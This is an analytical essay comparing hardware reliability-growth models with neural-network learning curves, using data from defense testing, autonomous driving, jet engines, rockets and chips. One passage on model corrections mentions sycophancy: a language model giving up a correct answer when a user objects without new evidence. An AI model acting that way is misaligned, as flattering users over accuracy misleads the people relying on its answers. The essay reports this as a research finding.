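Duane's line has no growth potential, meaning no upper limit on reliability, because under the power law the failure rate keeps falling towards zero. The power law and the idea of a growth potential soon conflict, as the earlier planning example shows. That machine had to grow from 50 to 200 hours between failures, which called for about 3,500 hours of testing at the historical average slope of 0.34.

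With an MS of 0.95 and a mean effectiveness of 0.70, the machine's growth potential is only 149 hours, if its design did not improve during the first phase. The planned curve passes that figure after about 1,470 hours of testing, and average fixes cannot deliver the growth planned beyond it. To reach 200 hours, the engineers would need fixes with a mean effectiveness above 0.79. To keep the goal within 80 per cent of the growth potential, they would need 0.84, which is close to the best on record. The slope of 0.34 was ordinary, so it did not reveal the problem.

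The department has a second planning model that includes the ceiling. It assumes that a machine starts with a large number of correctable modes whose rates vary according to a particular bell-like or skewed curve, the gamma distribution. The expected failure rate after t hours, if every mode found so far has its fix, is

failure rate = floor + d · B / (1 + kt)

where the floor is the reciprocal of the growth potential, B is the initial rate of all correctable modes and k is a constant that sets how quickly they appear. After a long test, the part above the floor shrinks in proportion to 1/t. This is the neural formula, a · n^(−b) + c, with an exponent of 1. The exponent follows from the assumed distribution, so the model is evidence that engineers need a floor and not that 1 is the right slope.

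### Refitting instead of diagnosing

To correct a network, a developer usually collects more examples of the kind of input it got wrong, along with the right answers, adds them to the training set and trains again. The developer does not have to find out why the network failed. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error over all the examples, and if there are enough new ones, it will reduce the error on them too.

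In the earlier example of a leaking seal, the engineer learned that heat had hardened the material, and could tell from this which other seals were at risk and what to change. Explanations of network failures are usually broader. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) sorts the causes into the operating environment, the data and the model, which interact. It treats the training set as part of the definition of the environment a system can work in, so an object missing from the training set lies outside the system's intended conditions. "The training set had too few pictures like this" is a useful diagnosis, but it identifies a gap in the data, not a faulty part of the network.

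An engineer can sometimes find a cause from one failure, by taking out the broken part and examining it, whereas a network generally needs a number of examples. The threshold of about 25 photographs per class in the experiments of Hestness and colleagues is for learning everything from scratch, and a trained network may need fewer to correct a single kind of error. If it did need 25, and the troublesome input turned up once in 100,000 photographs, a developer collecting at random would need on average 2.5 million photographs, compared with 100,000 for the first failure. Searching for such photographs or staging them would be much quicker.

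The variety of training examples matters as well as their number. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports training a language model on twenty new facts in succession. When the training repeated a single statement of each fact, the model later answered every test question wrong for many of the facts, and 225 of the 327 wrong answers about those facts contained material from a fact taught later. Yet the original statements kept a median of 69 per cent of the probability they had gained in training. The model had apparently retained the earlier facts, but later ones interfered when it was questioned. When the training used varied examples of each fact, this interference almost disappeared, although the model then failed every question for only three facts, which is too few for a firm comparison.

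Hardware has no close equivalent of this interference. Replacing a bearing does not make a seal installed a month earlier behave like the bearing.

### Answers that used to be right

Engineers can test a machine's parts separately so that a fix to one part doesn't invalidate the results for the others. The Department of Defense gives an example of a system with three subsystems tested for 8,000, 900 and 400 hours. Their estimated failure rates add up to 0.054 an hour, an MTBF of 18.7 hours. If engineers redesign the third subsystem, they have to repeat its 400-hour test, but the 8,900 hours of test results for the other two remain valid. This works only if the subsystems fail independently, and the department warns that faults at the interfaces need joint tests.

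Retraining gives a developer no such boundary, because it can change any parameter, and each parameter affects many answers. A negative flip is an answer that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted negative flips in five updates to openly available language models from four families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points with each update. But in one pair of versions, the older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the newer one chose the howler monkey.

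The researchers also gave the models short programming problems and ran the resulting code. On one set, each old model had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and its successor failed 10 to 17 of those. On a larger set, the old models had solved 121 to 296, and their successors failed 17 to 40 of those. These figures imply that each successor failed at least 5.7 per cent (17 out of 296) of the problems its predecessor had solved.

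These were whole new versions, which differ by far more than a few added examples, so the counts are a poor guide to what a small correction would break. The problems were also hard for these models, and each model had only one attempt at each, so some flips may reflect answers that a model gets right only some of the time. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) studied later stages of training in almost 30 combinations of model and method, and corrected its counts for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. It found mostly low to moderate losses. Training on small sets of worked reasoning caused almost no losses, while training on a large but narrow set of programming data caused consistently high ones. Larger models generally lost less.

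Some of the lost answers were in a sense still there, because models trained on code sometimes gave a number where the test required the letter of an option, or put the answer inside a program. A failure counter and a user would both treat these as failures, but the right format is probably easier to restore than a lost fact.

A correction may not last through even one training run. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tracked answers to olympiad questions across successive saved copies of a model and found that many switched back and forth between right and wrong. Stopping training at a slightly different moment will therefore change which questions the model answers correctly.

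One cause is geometric. A classifier divides its possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, and a correct prediction is safe if it lies well inside its region. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that adding new categories shrinks this margin for the old ones, so a small shift in a boundary can overturn even a confident prediction. A fix may also damage the behaviour closest to the one it corrects. A sycophantic language model gives up a right answer when a user objects without offering new information. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model to stand firm can also make it less likely to give up a wrong answer when the user supplies good evidence.

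Sheng and Lu tried to predict which answers would flip from how confident the old model had been. They scored the resulting ranking on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On multiple-choice questions covering many subjects, low confidence predicted flips fairly well, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84. On the smaller programming set, the scores were only 0.44 to 0.64, so a developer can't limit the retest to answers the old model was unsure of, at least for code.

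### Breakage sets a floor of its own

Whether an update reduces the total error depends on how much it repairs and how much it breaks. Let e be the old error rate, f the share of errors that the update corrects, and q the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

new error = e · (1 − f) + (1 − e) · q

If the error rate is 5 per cent and an update corrects half the errors, total errors fall only if q, the fraction of right answers the update breaks, is below 2.6 per cent. If the error rate is one in 10,000, q must be below one in 20,000, because there are more right answers to break for each wrong one the update can correct.

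If developers kept making updates with the same f and q, the error would settle where repairs and breakages balance, at

e = q / (q + f)

If each round corrected half the errors and broke 1 per cent of the right answers, the error rate would level off at about 2 per cent, even without blurred photographs or wrong labels. Measured learning curves keep falling over long ranges, so q, the fraction of right answers broken in each round, must shrink along with the error as the training set grows. But a developer who makes a series of small corrections, each focused on the latest complaint, has less reason to expect such a curve than an experimenter who retrains on a larger random sample.

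Hardware fixes can cause new faults, although the Department of Defense's projection models assume that they do not. The assumption is safer for a replaced seal than for a retrained network, because an engineer can identify the parts that touch the seal and could be affected by the change.

The hardware ceiling is also easier to break down into its causes than a network's error floor. An engineer can list the accepted failure modes and incomplete fixes that remain after testing, estimate a rate for each, and decide which are worth more money. Researchers usually infer a network's floor from the shape of its learning curve, a method that Ignatov's simulations showed to be unreliable. Even if they establish a floor, they still have to examine the remaining errors one by one to separate ambiguous inputs from wrong labels and from cases that the network could have learned.

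*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reviews some of the ways developers can reduce breakage. They can train the new model to imitate the old one's outputs as well as to learn the new examples, combine several models, or set an explicit limit on negative flips during training. They can also keep the old model and choose between the two answers case by case. Sheng and Lu did this by sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. This gave a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points, in only one of the three cases they discuss, because the old model also failed some requests that the new one had handled correctly.

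*Multimodal Abstention* proposes the method that comes closest to a local repair. It leaves the trained model's answers alone and adds only the option of declining to answer, with a threshold set on separate images to limit how many correct answers it suppresses. A developer therefore knows that the change may withhold an answer but will never replace one. The system still cannot answer the questions it declines.

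### Errors that nobody reported

Defenders of retraining can reply that changing everything at once is also its great advantage, because changes to shared parameters can improve other answers as well as damage them. Replacing one seal removes one failure mode, but a network that learns to recognise a cyclist in the rain may also get better at recognising pedestrians in the rain, even if no one has reported a failure with pedestrians.

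There is good evidence for this in general. The test examples lie outside the training set, so every drop in a neural learning curve comes from improvements on examples the network was not trained on. The updates that Sheng and Lu studied must have corrected more answers than they broke on average, because accuracy rose. Hutter's memorising learner, by contrast, can correct only the items it has seen, which is closer to how a machine behaves in the simple theory.

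Engineers can also spread a repair, but they do it by reasoning. Once they know that heat hardened the seal, they can replace every seal of the same material near a heat source. The extended version of Crow's projection model allows for fixes to failure modes that have not yet appeared, if engineers can estimate each mode's rate from analysis, a similar system or another test. Spreading a repair this way is slower than in a network and requires a correct diagnosis, but it produces a list of what has changed.

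The evidence for targeted corrections to networks is less favourable. Harmon and colleagues counted both the answers that went from wrong to right and those that went from right to wrong. General training in following instructions brought substantial gains in mathematics, but they attribute such gains largely to better use of knowledge the models already contained. Gains from further training on a specialised field rarely spread to other subjects. The small sets of reasoning examples that introduced few errors also corrected few.

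In the experiment with twenty facts, the repairs carried over to new uses. After training on varied examples, the model correctly answered 83.3 per cent of the questions that required applying a fact or combining it with others, but this fell to 73.9 per cent by the end of the twenty rounds. Its accuracy on general benchmarks fell further over the same rounds, from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent. A developer who tested only the new facts would have missed this larger loss.

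## Automated driving, where both curves have been applied

Engineers who build self-driving cars count failures per mile, much as Duane counted them per hour, and the neural networks in those cars learn from recorded miles of driving. Both curves therefore have distance on the horizontal axis, which makes driving a natural place to compare them.

The miles behind the two curves are seldom the same. The failure counts come from cars driving themselves, while the largest study of driving networks discussed here used only recordings of people driving. Such recordings don't include the consequences of the network's own mistakes, whereas test, analyse and fix works almost entirely from a system's own failures.

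### Disengagements as failures

Companies that test automated cars on California's roads must report every disengagement, which is when the car leaves automated mode and a human driver takes over. The state publishes these reports, which are among the few public records available to reliability researchers. Hong and colleagues note that analysts treat disengagements as failures. Hong and colleagues also recommend measuring exposure in miles driven, and they list earlier analyses that used linear regression, aggregated event counts and Bayesian estimates of the event rate.

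Min and colleagues (2022) came closest to Crow's method. They treated disengagements as repeated random events whose rate can change over time. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, describe the usual form of such models:

rate for one car at time t = baseline(t) · e^(effects of that car's circumstances)

All the cars share the baseline, and the circumstances can include the company and the mileage. Crow's power law is one possible baseline. Min and colleagues fitted both standard software-reliability formulas and a spline, a flexible curve joined from short segments, to the records of four manufacturers. The spline is a useful check because a formula that allows only improvement will show improvement even if there was none.

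The disengagement reports of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, show how a fitted line can overestimate reliability. Waymo's first report to California covers September 2014 to November 2015 and lists 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. By the end of its 2020 report, the running total was 773 in 4.8 million miles. The cumulative rate had fallen from one disengagement in 1,240 miles to one in 6,170, a growth slope of 0.66, which is above the Department of Defense's range for any kind of system. Duane's rule would put the current rate at that point at one disengagement in 18,000 miles, but the rate in Waymo's 2021 report was one in 8,000.

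That year Waymo was expanding its testing in San Francisco, where driving is harder than in the suburbs it had used before, so the cars had probably not got worse. In reliability terms, the operational profile changed, which the line could not account for.

Disengagements also differ from failures, and fitting a curve cannot correct for the difference. A cautious test driver takes over when nothing would have gone wrong, and an inattentive one misses a real error. Companies test on different roads and instruct their drivers differently, so comparing their rates means little. Researchers can choose another definition, as Pan and colleagues did when they counted errors in a simulated car's perception system, but that measures only one component. Once a company removes the driver, it can no longer count disengagements, even though failures matter most at that stage.

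### A forecast for 2081

Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, used a modified Crow-AMSAA formula to predict when driverless vehicles will be in general use. Perrone runs a company that makes self-driving systems. With α for the growth slope, as before, his formula is

fatality rate after t miles = a · s · t^(−α)

where a is the starting rate of fatal failures and s is the average number of deaths in a fatal incident. Setting the rate equal to a target and solving for t gives the miles required:

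t = (a · s / target)^(1/α)

For robotaxis he assumes a starting rate of 0.0001 incidents per mile, two deaths per incident, a target of one death in 100 million miles (close to the human rate) and a slope of 0.4. The starting death rate is therefore 20,000 times the target, and 20,000^2.5 is about 57 billion miles. He reduces this by a tenth because robotaxis do not have to drive everywhere. At an assumed billion miles a year, real and simulated together, a developer would need 51 years of reliability growth. A final test adds about nine months, and production and approval add five years, which gives 2081. He puts highway trucks, with five deaths per incident, at 2253.

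Perrone assumed the slope of 0.4. He chose it from the range of 0.3 to 0.5 that he uses to illustrate the formula, applied it to every type of vehicle from mining trucks to family cars, and left estimating it from data to future research. Repeating his robotaxi calculation with other ordinary slopes gives very different dates.

| Growth slope | Miles required | Years of reliability growth | Forecast |
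|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Duane's rule) | 400 million | 0.4 | 2051 |
| 0.4 (Perrone) | 57 billion | 51 | 2081 |
| 0.34 (average for systems measured by time or distance) | 4.5 trillion | 4,000 | about 6050 |
| 0.3 | 220 trillion | 195,000 | about 197,000 |

At a slope of 0.5, the testing takes under five months, and the date depends almost entirely on a separate assumption that cars must wait 21 years for fast enough computers. The starting rate matters as much as the slope. Perrone considers a starting rate of 0.01 plausible for an unproven system, which would multiply the test miles by 100,000.

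Perrone's result is best read as showing how sensitive a power-law forecast is to its slope when extended over many powers of ten. He calls his dates rough estimates and concedes that the model may be too conservative for vehicles that cause severe accidents. But a forecast that moves from 2051 to the year 6050 when the slope changes from 0.5 to 0.34 contains almost no information about dates.

### How driving networks improve with data

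Researchers test a driving network in two ways. In an open-loop test, the network predicts a path from a recorded scene, and they measure how far this path is from the one the human driver took. The recording stays the same whatever the network predicts. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the predicted path, so each error changes the network's later input.

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, ran the largest of these studies at Waymo, using 447,000 hours of manual driving over 5.6 million miles. They trained 84 networks of different sizes to predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users from the previous five seconds. For the best network at each amount of computing, the loss fell as a power law plus a constant, like the neural learning curves with an error floor. Their exponents relate loss to computing,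 not to data alone, so they aren't directly comparable with Duane's slope. With ten times the computing, the best results came from a network about four times as large, trained on a little under three times as many examples.

Baniodeh and colleagues could not say whether their constant is a true error floor. Some of it may come from the unpredictability of road users, but they also suspect limited data, heavy overlap between examples cut from the same drive, and the simplified scene description the network receives.

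In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA (2025) varied only the amount of training data. They doubled the training set nine times, from 16 hours to 8,192, and trained a network to turn camera images into a path for the next three seconds. The error in the car's final position fell towards a floor with a data exponent of 0.396. The exponent was 0.417 for the average error along the path and 0.399 for the share of predictions that missed by more than two metres. These exponents are close to the better hardware slopes.

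At 8,192 hours the error floor accounts for about 93 per cent of the remaining position error, so unlimited data of the same kind would lower that error by only about another 7 per cent. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1 per cent improvement would take 4,000 more hours of driving and a 5 per cent improvement 273,000. A larger network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours, so some of the floor is due to the small size of the network. The fitted curves also underestimated the data needed. A curve fitted to the runs of up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would reach an error that took 8,192.

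Zheng, Yang and colleagues worked with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto on *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), which used 10,000 to 4 million driving clips, about 30,000 hours at the largest. They fitted a power law with no error floor to the path error and found an exponent of 0.188, at which a tenfold improvement would take about 200,000 times the data. Most of the difference from NVIDIA's exponent of 0.4 comes from the floor that NVIDIA's formula subtracts. Without that subtraction, NVIDIA's position error has an average slope of only about 0.09 between the two ends of its curve.

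The study's more useful experiment kept the training set the same size and changed the mix of driving situations in it. Increasing the clips of one difficult type of lane change from 4,972 to 21,836 lowered the path error on it by 33 per cent. Increasing the clips of highway merging from 643 to 2,569 lowered the path error there by 23 per cent. At the general exponent of 0.188, a 33 per cent improvement would take about eight times as much data of every kind, or some 14 million more clips, compared with the 17,000 added for the lane change.

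This resembles a hardware engineer's fix, because the researchers found a weak spot and worked on it directly. Some learning also came without targeted work. Zheng, Yang and colleagues removed all clips of cars steering around obstacles on highways from the training data, and a network trained on 2 million other clips still handled the manoeuvre, apparently by combining highway driving with steering around obstacles at low speed.

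### Does open-loop error predict failures?

The three studies disagree about this.

| Study | Open-loop error | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Falls with computing, towards a constant | Failed scenarios also fall, towards a constant |
| Naumann and colleagues | Exponent about 0.4, with a floor | Distance between failures stops improving after 256 hours |
| Zheng, Yang and colleagues | Exponent 0.188, no floor fitted | Safety score rises quickly, then slows between 200,000 and 700,000 clips |

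NVIDIA's closed-loop measure is the nearest to Duane's, since mean distance between failures is MTBF measured in distance instead of hours. In two simulated highway scenes with little traffic, Naumann and colleagues counted a failure whenever the car left the drivable road. The distance between failures grew until the training set reached 256 hours and then stayed at about one kilometre, while the open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Enlarging the planning module did not help, nor did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) misreports this study as showing steady gains in both open-loop and closed-loop tests.

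The suggested cause is well known in imitation learning. Human drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to get back. In a closed loop, small errors move the car into positions missing from the training data, where it makes larger errors. One remedy is to record these near-failures, add the correct recovery and train again, which resembles the test, analyse and fix process used for hardware.

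Waymo's simulated failures did fall as networks grew. Baniodeh and colleagues attribute this to their controlled comparison, which changed only scale, whereas earlier researchers had compared networks of different designs. That can't be the whole explanation, because Naumann and colleagues also kept the design fixed while they added data. Waymo's definition of failure probably matters too. A 30-second scenario failed if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Two of these three conditions measure how well the network imitates people, as the training loss does, so it is less surprising that failures fell along with the loss. Baniodeh and colleagues say the range of compute they tested is too narrow to establish a power law for simulated failures.

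*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the starkest disagreement. Further open-loop training of the driving model AutoVLA raised its rate of collisions with pedestrians in closed-loop tests from 36 to 75 per cent. Two rounds of closed-loop training lowered it to 12 per cent. Another model, LAW, had few collisions before closed-loop training, mainly because it tended to stall.

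Open-loop error is therefore a poor substitute for a failure rate. It can follow simulated failures when researchers carefully enlarge one design, but it can also improve while driving stays the same or gets worse. All the closed-loop results come from simulators. None of these studies plots training data against failures on real roads, which is the curve required for a comparison with Duane.

### Crashes without a driver

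Crash rates avoid the problems of both disengagements and simulators, because a crash is a real failure and someone usually records it. In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a comparison covering the 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver through January of that year. They compared these cars with human drivers in the same cities, using rates estimated from police crash records. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

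The serious-injury figure depends on only a handful of crashes, and Waymo analysed its own fleet. Its cars also stay in areas it has chosen and mapped, and staff can advise them remotely. But those factors alone can't easily explain a difference this large, which counts against Perrone's inputs. With his starting rate and slope, a fleet would have about seven fatal incidents in its first 56.7 million miles, more than all of Waymo's serious crashes. If Waymo's billions of simulated miles also count, as they do in Perrone's model, the expected number falls below one. His formula can therefore fit either result, depending on how much a simulated mile counts.

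Crash rates do not yet show a growth slope. Waymo's comparison at 7.1 million miles found about four-fifths fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and its comparison at 56.7 million miles found roughly the same reduction. A slope of 0.34 would have halved the cars' crash rate over that eightfold increase in miles. But between the two comparisons, the company entered new areas and its researchers changed how they calculated the human rate. Many of the remaining crashes are also the fault of other drivers, so better software may reduce them only slowly.

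### Constant work for each nine

Engineers describe high reliability in nines. A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 per cent of the time has two, and each further nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth. Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer-vision team for Tesla's driver-assistance system, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that every nine takes the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

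On a power law with a slope of 0.4, each additional nine of reliability multiplies the total miles or data needed by 316. Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work can therefore be true only if exposure grows exponentially with effort, or if the slope gets steeper as the system improves.

Exposure has grown that way. During Karpathy's years at Tesla, the number of cars the company had sold rose more than tenfold, and customers did the driving. Waymo's driverless miles grew eightfold in the 15 months between its two crash comparisons. If miles kept growing at that pace and the slope were 0.4, Waymo would gain a nine about every three and a half years, and each nine would seem to people inside the company to take the same amount of work. This is only an illustration, because Waymo's injury-crash rate showed no such improvement.

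There is little evidence for a steepening slope. NVIDIA's curves flatten as data accumulates, and Waymo's loss curves bend towards a constant. Growing exposure is therefore the better-supported explanation, but exposure cannot keep growing at this rate for long. At a slope of 0.4, a further tenfold cut in the failure rate from its level at 56.7 million miles would take 18 billion miles. The next tenfold cut would take 5.7 trillion, which is more than all Americans drive in a year.

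Karpathy was talking about work, however, and that work can include choosing which miles to use. The 17,000 lane-change clips had the effect that about 14 million ordinary clips would have had, and engineers can repeat a dangerous situation in a simulator as often as they like. Such choices can make each nine easier to reach than the power law implies, but only for weaknesses that someone has already found. Getting from the fifth nine to the sixth requires fixing failures that a fleet has hardly ever encountered.

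## How hardware reached very low failure rates

Suppose a system averages one failure in its first 100 hours and then improves at Duane's slope of 0.5. Its current failure rate after t hours is 0.05/√t, so it would reach one failure in a billion hours (10^−9 an hour) after 2.5 × 10^15 hours. That is about 285 billion years of running, or 28 million years for a fleet of 10,000. Engineers would have to diagnose five million failures along the way, which would take about 14,000 years at one a day.

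Civil aviation builds systems to this standard, so its engineers must do something besides test, analyse and fix. The records of weapons, jet engines, rockets and computer chips help distinguish gains made by fixing failures from gains with other causes.

### Weapons that started too low

Before a major American weapon enters full production, military users try it under realistic conditions in an operational test. Bell, Avery and Wells report in *Reliability Survey of Military Acquisition Systems* that only 56 per cent of the systems tested between 1997 and 2013 met their reliability requirement, and that the share did not improve over the period.

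The National Research Council cites an estimate that the most expensive programmes met their requirements in 41 per cent of operational tests between 1985 and 1990, but in only 20 per cent between 1996 and 2000. In another count, 30 per cent of 170 systems have fallen short since 1985. These counts cover different sets of systems, so together they don't show a trend. Falling short seldom stopped a weapon. Half of the 52 systems evaluated from 2006 to 2011 missed their reliability threshold, and the Pentagon cancelled none of them.

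*State of Reliability* (2010), from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), gives examples of the low starting MTBFs that the Department of Defense blames for such results. The table covers infantry brigade equipment that soldiers tried in 2009. The hours are the mean time between failures serious enough to abort the system's work. The last column gives the factor by which total test time would have to grow to close the gap at the department's average slope of 0.34.

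| Equipment | Supplier's prediction, hours | Requirement, hours | Result, hours | Growth in test time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network kit for vehicles | 1,615 | 112 | 33 | 36 times |
| Ground sensor, urban | 4,187 | 105 | 25 | 68 times |
| Ground sensor, tactical | 1,258 | 127 | 52 | 14 times |
| Small ground robot | not given | 42 | 5.2 | 470 times |
| Small drone | not given | 23 | 1.5 | 3,100 times |

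The prediction for the urban sensor was too high by a factor of 167. The drone needed a 15-fold improvement, almost three times what even the most effective fixes on record would allow, so it needed a new design more than a longer test. DOT&E argued that reliability trades off against capability during design, because a sturdier system is heavier and costs more. Making the F-22 fighter acceptably reliable after its design was complete cost $700 million.

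The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, found in 2008 that Pentagon programmes had largely abandoned growth testing over the previous 15 years, so any failures in that period may not count against the method. But the share of programmes with a reliability growth strategy later rose from 55 to 92 per cent, and Bell and colleagues found no matching rise in the share that met their requirements. In their 2013 survey, 14 of 24 programmes with a growth curve succeeded, compared with 9 of 14 without one. Some programmes had drawn the curve only because DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, asked for it.

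Programmes did better if they had to reach a set reliability before entering the operational test. Of the 15 that met such a criterion, 13 later met their requirement. The Pentagon let the seven that missed the criterion go ahead anyway, and all seven failed. The sample is small, and a machine that does well in one test can be expected to do well in the next.

The contractor for an air-launched cruise missile discounted past failures after a fix, a misleading practice that DOT&E likened to judging a driver only by unpaid speeding tickets. In 2007, five years after the decision to produce the missile, its actual reliability was below 60 per cent.

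There may be less evidence on the reliability of military hardware in future. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites a government audit which found that the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) had 173 programmes on its oversight list in May 2025 and dropped 90 of them after an order to cut its staff.

### Jet engines

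Jet engines have improved far more. The usual measure is the in-flight shutdown rate, which includes both shutdowns by the crew and engines that stop by themselves.

| Engine or limit | Shutdowns per million engine hours |
|---|---|
| Jet airliners of the 1960s | 400 to 900 |
| Limit for twin-engine flights up to 120 minutes from an airport | 50 |
| Limit for flights up to 180 minutes away | 20 |
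| Limit for flights more than 180 minutes away | 10 |
| PW4000 on the Boeing 767 | 2.6 |
| CFM56-7B on the Boeing 737 | 2 |
| GE90 on the Boeing 777 | 1 |

The lower figure for the 1960s comes from SKYbrary's *Engine Failure During Takeoff* and the higher from AirlineRatings. The limits are from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), as quoted on Aviation Stack Exchange, which also gives the maker's figure for the GE90. Aviation Week's *Pratt&Whitney's PW4000 engine operating on the Boeing 767* gives the PW4000's rate, and *That's not something you see every day*, from the engine's maker, CFM, gives the CFM56-7B's. The makers' figures are undated, and makers have reason to publish their best ones. But even the limits, which regulators enforce, are 8 to 40 times lower than the lower figure for the 1960s.

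Shutdowns are also only one kind of engine problem. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found about one engine-related safety incident per 20,000 flight hours, or 50 per million. It rated 98 per cent of these as having no or very low risk of an accident.

As engines became more reliable, regulators relaxed the rules for crossing oceans. They at first required twin-engine aircraft to stay within 60 minutes' flight of an airport in case one engine failed. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Moments Milestones Old Faithful*, ICAO extended the limit to 90 minutes in 1964, and three-engine jets became exempt from any limit. In the 1980s regulators began to allow 120 minutes under ETOPS (extended-range twin-engine operations). Air & Space's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful* explains that airlines needed extra backup equipment, trained crews and a proving period of about a year, and that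 regulators wanted 12 to 24 months of reliable service before extending the time again. The 737 with CFM56-7 engines received approval for 180 minutes in 1999, two years after it entered service.

AOPA's *Turbine Pilot*, a 1999 article for pilots, attributes the safety record of long twin-engine flights to better engine and aircraft technology, more backup systems and special maintenance procedures. GE Aerospace, a partner in CFM, says it has continually improved its CFM56 engines since 1982 and that the fleet's shutdown rate has fallen by 65 per cent.

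That 65 per cent fall, a factor of about three, is the closest thing here to reliability growth within one family of engines. The GE90's rate represents a gain of at least 400-fold since the 1960s, so most of the improvement seems to have come from new designs, which started with better materials and the lessons of the old ones. The comparison is rough because the CFM fleet includes several generations and the company doesn't say when the fall began.

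A single power law with an ordinary slope can't explain the engine record either. At a slope of 0.5, a 400-fold improvement takes 160,000 times the running time. If airliners had run their engines for ten million hours when the rate was 400, they would have needed 1.6 trillion hours to reach a rate of one, but all the airliners ever built have run for a few billion engine hours at most. To fit that total, the slope would have to be close to 1, about twice Duane's.

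Engine durability doesn't always improve along with performance from one generation to the next. Aircraft Monitor, a consultancy, wrote in 2026 that the three main current engine programmes had delivered the fuel savings airlines wanted but wore out sooner than expected. These engines need more frequent workshop visits, which isn't the same as failing in flight.

### Rockets

Rocket engineers have much less running time to learn from. *Satellite statistics*, on the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's website Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 7,012 attempts to reach orbit, of which 395 (5.6 per cent) failed. In 2024 and the part of 2025 that the page covers, 11 of 439 attempts (2.5 per cent) failed. Duane's rule puts the current failure rate at half the cumulative rate, or 2.8 per cent. The agreement is probably luck, because the total mixes many unrelated rockets, and chance could easily have produced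 eight or 14 recent failures instead of 11.

*List of Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy launches*, doc.surf's copy of a Wikipedia page from June 2026, counts 631 launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 and the larger Falcon Heavy. Two rockets failed in flight, one delivered its main cargo but left a second satellite in too low an orbit, and another exploded on the ground before a test firing. If the explosion counts as a launch, these four failures came at roughly the 4th, 19th, 29th and 365th launches. The success rate was 90 per cent over the first 29 launches and 99.8 per cent over the 600 or so since.

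From these four failures, Crow's method estimates a growth slope of 0.67 and a current failure rate of one in 480 launches. The fit covers a little over two powers of ten in launches. But with so few failures, the 90 per cent interval for the slope runs from 0.36 to 0.89, and many other falling curves would fit as well.

Each failure led to a different kind of remedy:

- In 2012 one of the nine first-stage engines failed. The other eight burned for longer and still got the cargo to the International Space Station, so redundancy turned a loss into a partial success.
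- In 2015 a strut in the upper stage broke far below its rated load. SpaceX chose a different strut and said it would test every one individually.
- In 2016 a helium tank in the upper stage burst during fuelling. SpaceX changed the way it loaded helium and later redesigned the tank.
- In 2024 a sensor line in the upper stage cracked and leaked oxygen. SpaceX removed the line.

All three complete losses began in the upper stage, which SpaceX doesn't recover. It does recover the first stage, so engineers can look for worn parts before they fail. One booster, refurbished between flights, was still flying five years after its first launch, according to Ars Technica's *A Falcon 9 booster turns 5 years old* (2026).

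SpaceX also launches more often than anyone else. Newser's *SpaceX Continues Its Record-Setting Streak* (2026) gives 25 Falcon 9 launches in 2020 and 165 in 2025. Even at the 2025 pace, a failure rate of one in 480 would give engineers a failure to learn from only about once every three years. That failure rate is still about two million times higher than 10^−9, although a launch takes less than an hour or so.

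SpaceX's experience with Falcon 9 doesn't transfer completely to a new rocket. The Space Review's *Back in the win column* contrasts Falcon 9, which launched more than 100 times in the first eight months of 2025, with Starship, SpaceX's much larger new rocket, which lost its upper stage on three flights in a row before a successful flight in August.

### Computer chips

Chip engineers measure failure rates in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures per billion device-hours. One FIT is 10^−9 failures per device-hour, a rate some simple chips reach. By rough industry estimates, a typical chip's failure rate fell from about 1,000 FIT in the early 1970s to about 10 FIT in the 1990s. The number of transistors on an advanced chip rose from a few thousand to a few million over the same period, so the failure rate per transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. These estimates are too rough to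 test a power law. They also can't be plotted against a single running total of device-hours, because each new manufacturing process starts a new count.

Cleaner factories and better materials produced much of the gain, and so did screening, which removes weak chips before anyone uses them. In a common form called burn-in, the maker runs chips hot for hours or days and discards those that fail. Heat speeds up many kinds of chip failure by a factor of

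e^((E/k) · (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

where T₁ and T₂ are the normal and raised temperatures in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is an energy that depends on the kind of fault. With a commonly assumed E of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C.

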